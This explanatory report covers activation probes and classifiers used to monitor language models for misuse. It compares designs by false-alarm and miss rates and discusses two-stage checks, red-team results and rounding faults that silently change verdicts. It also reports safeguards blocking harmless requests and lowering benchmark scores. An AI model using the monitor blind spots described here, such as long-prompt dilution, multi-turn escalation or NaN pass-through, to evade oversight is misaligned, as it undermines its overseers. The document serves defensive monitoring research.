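Using only the highest-scoring token avoids dilution but causes false alarms, since a long prompt has far more harmless tokens that could score high. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, a 500-token prompt has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

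The design the researchers selected is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest of these averages. A harmful request can't be diluted by text outside its window, and a single odd token has less influence. This table compares the designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read the prompts as text:

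| Monitor | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10% | 88% | 36% |
| Running average, highest value | 1.0% | 14% | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.3% | 8% | 15% | 0.4% | 31% |
| Sliding windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% | 26% |
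| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 9% | 6% | 14% |

The last column covers conversations that start out harmless and become malicious over several turns. The sliding windows missed a quarter of these attacks, even though the training data included such conversations, presumably because no ten-token window contains the whole story. The running average looks much better here, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security, so it was mostly detecting the topic. (That percentage matches 46 conversations out of 61, so it is a rough figure.)

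Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found one that did about as well as the sliding windows. Training each probe 100 times from different random starting points and keeping the best helped much less than choosing a better design.

To compare monitors, the researchers combined all the error rates into a single score, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The sliding windows scored 2.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0%, and the simplest probe 6.2%. The simplest probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts, but the combined score doesn't show this, so anyone who wants to rely on a monitor needs the separate error rates.

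The probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models, so the researchers combined the two. A probe passes cases with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone. Another setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars are wide and often overlap, and the researchers got these results by varying the thresholds on the test data.

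This is strong evidence of the third kind, because every test set differed from the training data in a way the researchers had chosen. They also used separate data to set the thresholds for the results in the table. Google has since put misuse probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets. Even a 0.7% rate means 7,000 false alarms for every million harmless short prompts, which is a lot at Gemini's scale.

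### A probe as the first of two checks

Anthropic's first system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used two text classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system increased computation by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 conversations sampled from live traffic, or about 19.

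Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this with a linear probe that reads the activations of all layers while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a text classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. They ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which means that the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. Scaled to a million exchanges, the results were:

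| Stage | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Read by the probe | 1,000,000 |
| Passed on to the text classifier | about 55,000 |
| Flagged by the whole system | about 500 |

Letting the probe refuse 5.5% of all requests by itself would be unacceptable, but it can send that many to a second check. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager.

Two modest checks used in sequence can produce more reliable flags than either could alone. Suppose again that 100 cases in a million are bad. The first check catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it sends 95 bad cases and about 50,000 harmless ones to the second check. The second check catches 95% of the bad cases it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 90 true flags and about 500 false ones, so roughly one flag in seven is correct instead of one in 112.

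This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If harmless cases that fool the first check are ten times as likely to fool the second, there will be 5,000 false flags. A probe may be less likely than a second text classifier to repeat the first one's mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards, the probe's scores matched a text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other. Adding the probe to a text classifier also stopped more attacks than adding a second text classifier, which takes far more computation to run. The researchers used the test data to choose how much weight to give each score in a pair, but the pair with the probe did almost as well with equal weights.

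That is good evidence that monitoring activations as well as text helps. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

The new system's biggest improvement is that it needs about an eighth of the computation of an earlier two-stage version that used only text classifiers. It isn't clearly better at blocking attacks. People trying to defeat the safeguards found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier version. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be nearly 50%. The new system also flagged slightly more live traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.036%.

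A monitor can have a low average false-alarm rate even if most of its false alarms fall on one group of users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests the safeguards cut the model's score on graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. These figures describe the safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much a probe contributed. Still, someone deciding whether to rely on a probe would want to know its false-alarm rate for each group of users.

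OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own internal use of AI. Its system also starts with activation probes, called "Layer 0", followed by a language model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. In all three companies' systems, the developers decided what the probes should detect.

### How much evidence each use needs

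The evidence a monitor needs depends on what happens after it raises a flag, and on what happens when it doesn't.

| Use | Main risk | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which cases people read first, when they will read them all | Wasted effort | Held-out accuracy and a gain over text monitors |
| Sending extra cases to a second check, with all existing checks kept | Cost of the second check | The above, plus the false-alarm rate at the threshold |
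| Deciding which cases get a second check at all | Bad cases that nobody sees | The above, plus the miss rate at the threshold, on familiar and new kinds of input |
| Refusing a request or stopping a model without a second check | Harm to innocent users | All of the above, plus false-alarm rates in operation for each kind of user or request |
| Correcting an answer | New mistakes | All of the above, plus a causal test and a net gain in correct answers |

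A probe that sends cases to a second check needs less evidence about its false alarms than one that acts alone, but not less evidence about its misses. In Anthropic's system, the probe alone clears 94.5% of exchanges, so the text classifier can't catch anything the probe misses among them. A probe that only adds cases to an existing check doesn't carry this risk.

The stakes also affect where to set the threshold. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyber tasks, and that its classifiers will therefore continue to block some harmless requests.

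False alarms are fairly easy to measure in operation because someone can examine the flagged cases. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% includes both correct and false flags, and is equivalent to 500 flags per million exchanges. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were bad, at most 100 of those 500 flags could be correct, so at least 80% would be false.

Misses are much harder to measure. Suppose the monitor from the first table has passed 990,000 cases, ten of them bad. An auditor who reads 10,000 of these at random has about a 90% chance of finding no bad cases. By the 3/n rule, that result shows only that fewer than about 300 in a million passed cases are bad. But only 100 of the original million cases were bad, so the audit could not rule out a monitor that missed all of them.

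Live results therefore have to be combined with tests on known bad cases. OpenAI says its ways of evaluating its monitors include recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Tests without a determined adversary overstate how reliable a monitor will be against one.

### When rounding changes the verdict

A monitor can also behave differently in operation because of how computers round numbers. Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on the batch size, which is how many requests it handles at once. The same prompt can therefore produce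 slightly different activations at busy and quiet times.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how changing the batch size and number format affected 768 probes for three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each probe with one combination of these settings, then tested it with others. The probes judged whether film reviews were positive and whether text messages were spam. Some read the last token of the prompt, and others read a token that the model generated after it.

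| Token the probe reads | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | Verdicts that changed | Where the generated text matched | Where it differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the 20th token, nearly nine times as many verdicts changed as the accuracy figures suggest. These changes don't show up in accuracy because they cancel out. If 14 wrong verdicts become right and 13 right ones become wrong, 27 people get a different answer, but the number of correct verdicts rises by only one. The changes barely affected AUROC either, which moved by at most 0.05 percentage points because the cases that flipped were close to the threshold and the overall ranking hardly changed.

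Most of the flips happened because the language model generated different text. When two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the text after it then differs too. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size gave a different token at position 20 in a quarter of cases. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size never altered a recorded token or a verdict.

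Rounding is a minor problem for probes that read prompts and a larger one for those that read answers. Developers can reduce it by using software whose results don't depend on the batch size, or by running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before the probe reads it. Otherwise, they should measure how often individual verdicts change. Such changes matter most when a monitor acts alone, because it might refuse a request that it would allow at another time.

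Khatri expects real safety probes to be more sensitive than these, because their tasks are harder and more cases fall near the threshold. Monitors that compare a vector with its neighbours may also be more sensitive. With bfloat16, the sets of ten nearest neighbours overlapped by only about 95% when the batch size changed, even at the prompt. Khatri didn't test such monitors, which include many that use unlabelled codes.

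A cruder fault occurred with one of the models, Gemma 3 4B. Its activations were too large for another 16-bit format, float16, so most of the stored values came out as "not a number". In most programming languages, checking whether such a value exceeds a threshold returns false, so a simple monitor would pass every case without a warning.

Developers also have to decide what happens if a probe crashes or takes too long. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a program for running probes on live traffic that offers two choices. It can "fail open" and let the model continue, which suits a monitor of answer quality, or "fail closed" and stop the request, which suits a safety check. The program also has to collect the right activations. In vLLM, a widely used system for running language models, some models' layers return two vectors that have to be added to give the hidden state a probe normally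 reads. If the software takes only the first vector, the probe will still return a score, but it will be based on the wrong numbers.
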